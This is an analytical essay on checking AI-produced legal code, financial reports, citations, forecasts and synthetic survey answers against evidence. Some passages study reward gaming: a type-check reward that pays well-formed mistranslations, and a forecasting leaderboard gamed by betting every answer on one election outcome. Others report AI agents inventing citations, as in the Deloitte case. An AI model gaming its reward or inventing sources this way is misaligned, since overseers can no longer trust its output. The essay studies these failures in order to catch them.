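The kernel checks the program but not whether it matches the statute, so a mistranslation can pass. This can happen with the German deadline rules, which Heydari and Leowald use as their simplest example. A one-month period ends on the same day of the next month, or on the last day of that month if the date doesn't exist. If the deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, it moves to the next working day.

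Suppose an event on Friday 31 March 2028 starts a one-month period. There is no 31 April, so the period ends on 30 April, which is a Sunday. Monday 1 May is a public holiday, so the correct deadline is Tuesday 2 May. A program that accounts for weekends but not public holidays would return 1 May.

Heydari and Leowald name two constraints for the kernel to prove: the deadline is never earlier than the event, and never earlier than the date before any extension. The faulty program satisfies both for every date. A program that added ten years to every deadline would also satisfy them. A test case with the correct deadline for a holiday would catch the faulty program's mistake, but someone has to think of that case and work out the deadline.

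Developers can also adjust the code until it gives the result they expect. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that encodes financial regulations and the facts of a case, then uses a solver to check whether both can hold at once. If they cannot, the case contains a violation. When the solver fails to find a violation that the developers expect, the system rewrites the encoded constraints until the solver finds it. Finding the expected violation is therefore only weak evidence that the encoding is faithful.

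Heydari and Leowald accept that the code may contain the wrong rule. They argue that ordinary language models face the same problem and also invent sources and miscalculate, so their design can only be an improvement. They are probably right about arithmetic, but an error in code recurs in every case that uses the faulty line. In Han and colleagues' test on the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5 mistranslated the line that calculates the refund. Every return with a refund came out wrong, and only 35.3% of returns were fully correct, although 91.4% of individual lines were.

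### Ways to catch a mistranslation

One remedy is to translate the same rule several times and compare the results. Heydari and Leowald cite work outside law that reached 99% soundness with this approach. Vernie and Grabmair's method does it for statutes in four steps:

1. Each model writes the provision as a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations.
2. Another model matches the conditions that mean the same thing in different trees.
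3. A solver lists every combination of facts on which two trees give different answers.
4. A model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

Running the trees was essential because pairs with nearly the same structure still gave different results in many cases. A reviewer who compared only their structure would have missed these differences. However, the method depends on the matching in the second step, whose accuracy Vernie and Grabmair could not measure. It also detects only disagreements, so it will miss an error if all the models misread a provision in the same way, which is quite possible when they were trained on similar texts.

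Test cases are another remedy. Heydari and Leowald propose taking them from legal commentaries and worked examples, and using software to generate hundreds of thousands more that test every condition both when it is met and when it is not. Each case also needs a correct answer, which is harder to produce than the input. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* avoids some of this work by comparing results for similar taxpayers. If two people differ only in income, the one who earns more should usually not owe less tax. Tests like this can expose an error without anyone knowing the exact tax due, but they would miss a program that overcharges everybody by 5%.

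Experts can also review the code. Catala makes this easier by placing each paragraph of law next to its translation. Merigoux and colleagues planted a bug by reversing a "less than or equal to" sign, then tested the approach with 18 law students who had never programmed. After a short briefing and a question session, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the bug.

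The researchers found this encouraging for students who had received a two-hour introduction, and the students were also at a disadvantage because they were French and reading American tax law. Trained specialists would presumably do better. Still, five of the seven people willing to certify the code were certifying code that contained a mistake.

Records of real decisions, like the Korean company reports, provide a check that doesn't depend on the translator's reading, but they also contain errors. An audit found that software had extracted about 2% of the companies' statements incorrectly. Correcting these errors changed a close split over the grace period into the 130 to 59 result.

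### The kernel's verdict as a reward

The fifth step would use the results of these checks as rewards for training. In Heydari and Leowald's basic scheme, a program earns full credit if it passes the type check and the tests, partial credit if it passes only the type check, and no credit otherwise. They propose to train with GRPO, which compares each program's score with the average for its group.

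This combination can reinforce well-formed mistranslations as strongly as correct translations. Suppose a model writes eight translations of a difficult provision. None passes the tests, but two pass the type check and earn 0.5 each. The group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.217, so each of the two gets an A of +1.73. A fully correct translation gets the same A when two of the eight pass the tests.

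In the paper's more detailed version, the kernel's verdict decides whether a reward is positive or negative. This doesn't help by itself, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when no draft passes, the least bad one still ends up with a positive score. The paper also proposes resampling groups in which every draft fails. That would solve the problem if partial passes count as failures, which the paper leaves unclear.

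Heydari and Leowald call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because a sound checker cannot reward anything it cannot certify. But the kernel certifies only that a program is well formed and meets the listed tests and constraints, so a model can earn the full reward while getting the rest of the statute wrong. They also score faithfulness by translating the code back into ordinary language and comparing it with the statute. That step would almost certainly require a language model, which would bring back the kind of judge they reject in the first step of their argument.

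Researchers have already trained models against other rules written as code, such as access policies, so doing the same with legal rules is practical. Tax forms look like the best place to start, because independent returns with known answers exist and a developer can keep some of them out of training. Few other areas of law have anything similar.

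## Checking the figures and sources in a market report

The invented market sentence from the first section gives a market size of $4.0 billion in 2025, growth of 12% a year and a size of about $7.0 billion in 2030. To check that the three figures agree, a program compounds the growth over five years:

4.0 × 1.12⁵ = 4.0 × 1.762 ≈ 7.05

The sentence passes the check, which would have caught a writer who counted six years instead of five ($7.9 billion) or forgot to compound ($6.4 billion). But passing doesn't show that the 12% is right, since "3% a year to $4.6 billion" and "25% a year to $12.2 billion" would pass too. The analyst may even have chosen the $7.0 billion first and calculated the growth rate from it (11.8%, which rounds to 12%), in which case the 12% is no evidence for the forecast.

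The program also has to allow for rounding. "$4.0 billion" can stand for anything from $3.95 billion to $4.05 billion, and "12%" for anything from 11.5% to 12.5%, so any 2030 figure between about $6.8 billion and $7.3 billion is consistent with the other two.

Recalculation is one of several checks that a program can run on the sentence and the report around it:

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that still passes |
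|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | The figures agree with one another | The growth rate is wrong |
| Units and currency | Both figures in a comparison are in, say, millions of US dollars | One counts sales at factory prices, the other at shop prices |
| Reconciliation with filings | A supplier's revenue matches its official accounts | Some of that revenue comes from products outside the market |
| Totals and segments | The regions or products add up to the total | A region is missing from both |
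| Source date | The source dates from 2025 | It repeats an estimate from 2022 |
| Figure on the cited page | The page contains "$4.0 billion" | The page gives it for a different market |

Reconciling the report with company filings is the most informative of these checks because it uses evidence that the report's writer did not produce. If the accounts of three suppliers show combined sales of $4.6 billion in this market, its size cannot be $4.0 billion. The check is weaker when the combined sales are below the reported market size. Sales of $3.1 billion are compatible with a market of $4.0 billion or $5.0 billion, depending on how much the private suppliers sell.

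### Validation rules for company filings

Company accounts are unusually easy for a program to check. Companies that report to the SEC file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that uses machine-readable labels to identify what each figure measures, its period and its unit. The names of the measures come from a standard dictionary called a taxonomy. A program can therefore fetch a supplier's 2025 revenue without interpreting text, and it can check the figures against one another.

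XBRL US, a nonprofit that promotes the format, has a Data Quality Committee that writes free validation rules. Its charter lists the errors that the rules should detect. They include:

- missing calculation relationships, which leave a program unable to tell which items should add up to a total;
- the wrong scale or unit, such as 250 dollars where the company means 250 million;
- the wrong sign, such as a negative number under a label that already means "loss";
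- the wrong reporting date.

Later rules check for labels that don't belong together and labels that the taxonomy no longer supports, according to XBRL International's *Data Quality Committee Seeks Public Review of Additional Validation Rules and Guidance*. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, included rules from the Data Quality Committee in its 2020 taxonomy.

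XBRL US's *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* (2016) reports that errors in the data covered by the first set of rules fell by 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The fall was 70% for the largest companies and 60% for smaller ones. This is good evidence that companies fix the errors a free check flags, but it does not measure the errors that the rules miss.

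XBRL International's *Making a difference* says that such rules cannot detect every error but are very good at finding inconsistencies, mismatches and implausible values. They do not catch a false figure that is plausible and consistent with the other figures. For example, if a company invents $20 million of sales and adds the same amount to its total revenue and to the money its customers owe, the accounts still add up.

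A checker can test the $4.0 billion market size only against whatever supplier revenue appears in company accounts, because no company files a figure for the whole market.

### Finding a figure and analysing it

AI agents now do much of the work of looking up figures, and they do it well when the data is well organized. Daloopa (2026), a company that sells a database of company financials, gave 500 retrieval questions to agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents got about 90% right with Daloopa's database, up to 71 percentage points more than when they searched the public web. Daloopa has a commercial interest in that result, but its account of the remaining errors is useful. All three agents did worse on companies outside the US, whose financial years more often end in a month other than December. If a company's financial year 2025 ended in March 2025, it earned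 most of its "2025" revenue in 2024. A source-date check would miss a mix-up between financial and calendar years because the document and the label both give the right year.

Analysis is harder to score. The best-known test is from the evaluation company Vals AI. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) introduced it with 537 questions by financial experts, and the best models of the time struggled to answer half of them correctly. The harder second version, described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), has 927 questions on public companies. An agent has two hours per question and six tools, including a search of SEC filings and a calculator.

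Three language models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check scores zero overall. Vals AI also reports a stricter score that counts only answers that pass every check. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9% with partial credit, and no model reached 46% on the stricter measure.

The scores by category separate finding from analysing better than the average does:

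| Type of question | Top scores, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Earnings, and general questions about filings | above 70% |
| Changes in disclosure; share price reactions | mid-60s |
| Adjusting reported profits; comparing similar companies | 45–50% |
| Valuing takeovers from past deals; building financial models | low 20s |

A question in the last row might ask whether one fashion company could justify buying another under stated assumptions. The agent has to find a dozen inputs, apply the industry's conventions and carry exact numbers through many steps, so one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

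Scores have risen since June, though some of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers version 2.1, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon (68.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (67.9%). Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5% and cost 18 cents per test, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Vals AI chose questions with a single unambiguous answer, but such questions are hard to find. One asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2025 or 2020. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. A model answered that Centene as a whole owed no rebate but some of its local plans did, and cited a news report of $87.5 million in rebates to Missouri customers in September 2025. It lost credit because the checks required it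 to state that Centene owed no rebate in either year. The expected answer is defensible because the rebates may relate to earlier years, but the model's answer looks at least as good, so this is probably a false rejection.

Other benchmarks grade broader work. FrontierFinance, from the financial AI company Samaya AI (2026), has 220 tasks, such as screening for investments and analysing a sector, each graded on about 52 criteria. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% and Samaya's own system 56%. Deep FinResearch Bench grades complete investment reports on a four-point scale. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 2.84 for professional analysts and 2.31 for AI, but that comparison dates from the spring, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

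### Whether the cited pages support the report

A "deep research" agent searches the web, sometimes through hundreds of pages, and writes a report with citations. DeepResearch Bench tests such agents on 100 doctoral-level research tasks. According to *O-Researcher* (2026), the benchmark scores each report and its citations separately. The report score, RACE, covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The citation score, FACT, measures whether the sources support the claims. A well-organised report with bad citations can therefore still get a high RACE score.

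In the benchmark's original results, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that such scores are too high because they are calculated as if all the links were real, although agents invent 3% to 13% of them. The size of the effect depends on how an evaluator treats dead links. If 10 of 100 links are fake and 81 of the other 90 support their claims, accuracy is 90% among working links but 81% overall.

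Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures in *Cited but Not Verified*. Their program splits each report into sentences and matches each sentence to its citation. It then tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. A model judges the last two. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
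|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a checker that tests only those two things would not have detected the decline.

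The method probably exaggerates the problem. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence of the agent's own analysis can fail. The judge also fails uncertain cases. The sample may be smaller than the paper states, since success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are possible with 30 queries per model but not with 130. The ranking of the three columns is more believable than the exact percentages, and it matches Verma's finding that models mistake pages on the right topic for pages that support the claim.

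Some errors arise when agents pass notes to each other. Many systems have several "researcher" agents and an "orchestrator" that combines their findings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes to the step where they began. In one report, the orchestrator paraphrased a note that cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and dropped the citation. In another, a note on how central banks manage their reserves cited one World Bank document, but the final report cited a different one, a swap that a topic check would not catch.

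Investment reports show the same faults. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One AI-written report gave February 2024 as the end date of a UK competition investigation into Amazon, but the official page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly gave the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed.

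The Synopsys sentence gives the right figure but cites a fake source, so a single verdict on it will mislead. *CompareDR* (2026) has its model judge give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true given all the evidence. The judge is not allowed to excuse a bad citation because a better source supports the claim, or to treat a page that failed to load as contradicting the claim.

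### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the report cost A$440,000, and Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, drew attention to its false references.

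DEWR had looked at the references before publication. In emails that DEWR later released, an official listed 12 formatting problems in the draft, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. A link check can only test references that have links, and the invented books had none.

The table sets the errors that journalists put to the department against the checks that would have flagged them.

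| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed do not exist, and an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist either | Lookup in a library catalogue or journal index |
| A citation for the *Amato* case that belongs to an unrelated migration case | Citation lookup that compares case names |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has neither those words nor those paragraphs | Text search |
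| A quotation from paragraph 9, cited to paragraph 30 | Text search with paragraph numbers |
| A real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title | Journal lookup that compares titles |
| The same article cited to justify principles of software design, although it reportedly argues against excessive conditions on welfare | Reading the article |

So simple lookups would have caught nearly everything, but they would also have flagged references that may be genuine. Someone who later checked the references one by one listed several government documents, including a 2020 factsheet, as "unable to find". The same table listed interview records as "accurate", though Deloitte held them on file and no outside reader can check them.

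Deloitte told the government that staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR demanded the final instalment back in a letter that it released, and the firm repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The corrected version from September also needed corrections, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) notes that a further update replaced it in February 2026.

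Deloitte says that none of the corrections affect its findings, which may be true because the review also relied on interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the system's code. But if a firm can replace invented sources without changing any of its conclusions, those sources never supported the conclusions, and looking up the citations cannot show what did.

### Errors that pass every check

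A report can mislead an investor even if its arithmetic is correct, its sources are real and its quotations are accurate. The next three examples use invented figures.

A writer can define the market to suit the conclusion. Suppose a supplier sells $0.6 billion of products in the $4.0 billion market, a share of 15%. The writer wants to call it the market leader, so the report covers only online versions sold in North America. That market is worth $1.2 billion, and the supplier has $0.48 billion of it, or 40%. Both shares are correct and reconcile with the accounts. A program can flag that two sources use different definitions. Which definition to use depends on which products buyers see as alternatives and on what the reader wants to know.

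Agreement between sources can be an illusion. If five reports all put the market at $4.0 billion, a checker that looks for a second source will find four. But they may all have copied one estimate. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The typical error of the average of n estimates is then

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If five estimates each have a typical error of 20% (σ = 20%) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), their average has a typical error of about 9%. If all five are copies (ρ = 1), the error of the average is still 20%. At ρ = 0.5, it is about 15%. A program can trace citations back to a common origin, but only if the reports name their sources.

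A missing competitor is hard to notice because nothing in the report conflicts with its absence. Suppose the report lists three suppliers with sales of $1.6 billion, $1.4 billion and $1.0 billion. The figures add up to the reported total of $4.0 billion, and each matches the supplier's accounts. But a private company that files no public accounts sells another $1.0 billion, so the market is worth $5.0 billion and the leader's share is 32%, not 40%. An outside list of suppliers would help catch the omission if it included the private company, just as a list of required clauses helps catch missing clauses in a contract.

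Finally, a figure can be true and well sourced but irrelevant. Investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater spend much of their time deciding which information matters, and Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could make the same decisions in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The investors considered a headline about President Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, but one about his threat of new tariffs on China highly relevant.

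According to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, leading models agreed with the investors only about half the time with a basic prompt. Instructions written by experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. An open model trained on the investors' decisions reached 84.7%. Bridgewater's partner in the study sells the training service. Models from late 2026 may do better.

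The result still suggests that a checker can learn some of this judgement from examples. But it learns one firm's view of what matters, and the researchers needed the experts even to produce good examples. They first paid outside contractors to label the documents, and many of those labels were wrong.

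## Checking market forecasts against what happened

An outcome check compares a prediction with what later happened, so unlike the earlier checks, it can show whether the invented market turns out to be worth about $7.0 billion in 2030. The forecast must state exactly what will happen, by when, and which source will determine the result. "About $7.0 billion in 2030" is too vague because research firms may publish different sizes for the same market. "The three largest suppliers will report combined revenue above $5 billion for 2027" would be specific enough.

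Checking a forecast's reasoning means judging whether the evidence supports the forecast, which is separate from checking the outcome. Suppose an analyst predicts higher revenue because hospitals will buy more machines. Hospitals buy fewer, but a shortage doubles the price and revenue rises anyway. The forecast passes an outcome check even though the reasoning was wrong. A well-reasoned forecast can also fail an outcome check, since an event with a true probability of 90% fails to occur one time in ten.

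### The Brier score

Forecasters who deal in uncertain events state probabilities, and the usual way to score them is the Brier score. For a forecast p, it is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The squaring rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q, the average score of a forecast p is

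q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. When q is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21, one of 50% averages 0.25, and one of 100% averages 0.30. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would encourage exaggeration, because a forecast of 70% would average 0.42 and one of 100% only 0.30.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works for a forecaster who wants a good average score, but not for one who only wants to finish first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions about US politics that all depend on an election with even odds. A developer can have the model assume one winner and answer every question accordingly. The model will fail badly half the time, but it may top the leaderboard when the assumption is right.

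### How little ten outcomes show

Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. Ana knows this and always says 70%, while Ben always says 50%. After one event, there is a 30% chance that Ben is ahead. After ten, there is a 65% chance that at least seven have happened, which puts Ana ahead. The chance of a tie is 20%, and the chance that Ben leads is 15%.

Small differences in skill take far longer to show. Cleo always says 60%, and her score is on average only 0.01 per event worse than Ana's. After ten events, she will be ahead of Ana 35% of the time. Ana's expected lead per event reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an average) only after about 340 events.

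The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts of market sizes in 2030 could all miss because of one recession, so they are closer to a single test than to twenty.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. AI then solved one, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a true probability of 5% happen about one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, which is stronger evidence of poor forecasting, though some experts think these misses amount to one large correlated error.

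### Training a model on resolved questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the Brier score. The training data were 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Each question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. The model gave a probability p that the answer was yes and received a reward of −(p − y)², where y was 1 for yes and 0 for no. It trained on the questions in date order, and on each only once, because a second pass would have taught it the answers.

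Standard GRPO made the model overconfident because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and in a group of four answers two say 90% and two say 100%. The 100% answers score slightly higher if the event happens (0 against −0.01) and much lower if it doesn't (−1 against −0.81), so the 90% answers score better on average. But with two answers on each side, the division turns both the small gap and the large one into +1 and −1. The 100% answers then get +1 nine times out of ten and −1 once, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

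As predicted, the trained model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. It gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance. Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then drifted into Chinese or gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

Their best version used a different algorithm and 100,000 extra software-generated questions, and it combined seven answers for each forecast. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

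| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, so the trained model's forecasts may have contained some information that the market price did not. The simulation allowed one cent per bet for costs. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, calls for stricter testing, with conservative cost estimates and different market conditions. Three of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the extra questions.

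This model worked only from the headlines in its prompt and never learned to look for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment in which an agent searches for evidence on a stream of live questions and receives a reward once the outcomes are known.

### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tests AI systems only on events that have not happened yet. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. It compares the systems with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

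In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), later projected that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months before the central estimate, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time.

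The human forecasts date from 2024, so FRI had to compare people and machines on different questions, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but FRI lists the same weakness among its caveats. Rankings can also change as more questions are resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April.

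A more serious problem is that ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt for its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On ForecastBench's index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market price more than the model's own forecasting ability.

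The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the bots. Both sides answer the same questions at the same time. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against a team of ten professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
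| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, too few to show which team was better: its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap was also far from significant, although four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. On 5 September an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Together, these results put the best AI systems about level with the best people on questions that resolve within months.

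### When the answer leaks into the test

Live tests are slow, so developers often test a model on past events, asking it to forecast as if it were still, say, 2023. But the model's training text may already include the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve and forecasts a rise in inflation. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, it can draw the forecast from that commentary instead of the statement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that cleaning the test data cannot fix this, because the information is in the model's weights.

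Testing a model only on events after its stated training cutoff helps, but Paleka and colleagues show that these dates are unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answers disclaimed any knowledge of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Using only events after the model's release date is safer.

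Search can also leak later information, because website owners update old pages without changing the date and search engines use later knowledge to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Company data has the same weakness. Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

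The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 picks only questions from 2021 that have already resolved, including "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so the answer must be no. Similarly, "Will this supplier go bankrupt before 2035?" enters a 2026 test set only if the supplier has already gone bankrupt. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any of the possible answers.

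Questions written afterwards from news stories have their own bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what did not. On one such set, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

Questions with clear-cut outcomes may also differ from the ones a business needs answered. A test can include "Will Tesla deliver more than 400,000 cars this quarter?" because Tesla publishes the number. It will probably leave out "Will demand for clinic software shift towards smaller suppliers?", which has no agreed measure. A high score on the first kind of question is only indirect evidence of accuracy on the second.

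As precautions, Turtel and colleagues tested only on forecast dates after the last training question had resolved, kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and had another model flag news that revealed the outcome. Filters like these can miss leaks, and a small live test may be too weak to confirm the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also ran a live test on 64 markets but said this was too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

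### Simulated consumers

Before launching a product, a company often shows people a description of it and asks how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers such a survey in the role of a consumer. Researchers treat the human answers as the outcome and check how closely the model's answers match them.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 US participants. When they asked GPT-4o for a number, it usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. They therefore derived the rating from text:

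1. The model receives a person's age, income and other details, sees the product description, and says in a sentence or two how likely it is to buy.
2. A second model converts this answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating.
3. A program measures how similar the answer is to each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

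If the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60, subtracting 0.50 from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.30, gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%, and an average rating of 4.0.

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The first compares the spread of ratings and equals 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. GPT-4o scored 0.26 when it gave numbers and 0.88 with the text method. The second compares which products people and models preferred. Human averages are noisy, so the researchers divided the correlation between model and people by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The text method reached 90% on this ratio, which is not the share of answers that were right. For example, if the two human halves correlated at 0.7, the model would correlate with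 people at 0.63.

A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received no personal details, its spread of ratings matched people's even better, at 0.91, but its score on preferences fell from 92% to 50%. The human averages were nearly all close to 4.0, so a program could produce a realistic spread of ratings by treating every product the same, without identifying which ones people preferred.

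Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so they do not know how well the method would work on others. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the choice between natural and formal wording for the reference statements changed accuracy by 29 percentage points. The method found the exact rating for 65% to 77% of 69 test answers.

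A model can also predict buyers' ratings correctly without identifying the reasons for them. Pandey and Jajoo asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreen concepts and explain their ratings in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026). They used the same text method for some of their simulated respondents. The women's reasons helped predict their ratings, but the models' reasons often repeated the selling points in the product description. A correct average rating is of little use to a company that lowers the price when buyers actually dislike the texture.

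### From past products to a new one

The 57 product concepts were hypothetical, so the models' training data probably did not include people's ratings of them. This makes the study a better test of the method on new products than one based on famous brands. But all 57 were personal care products, which people discuss constantly online, and Maier and colleagues think this probably explains the method's success. The result supports using the method to screen another toothpaste, but gives much less support for using it on a product unlike anything on sale.

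Opinion polling gives some evidence of how quickly accuracy drops. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a study in which synthetic respondents came within about 4 percentage points of people on a question pollsters ask often, but were off by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. In another study they cite, synthetic respondents had a correlation of at least 0.90 with voters overall but about 0.02 with political independents in 2020.

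Tigre and Souto separate two causes of error. The panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, which a company can often fix by reweighting the panel. Or the model may answer differently from real customers of the same age and income, which reweighting does not fix. The company needs answers from real people to distinguish the two causes.

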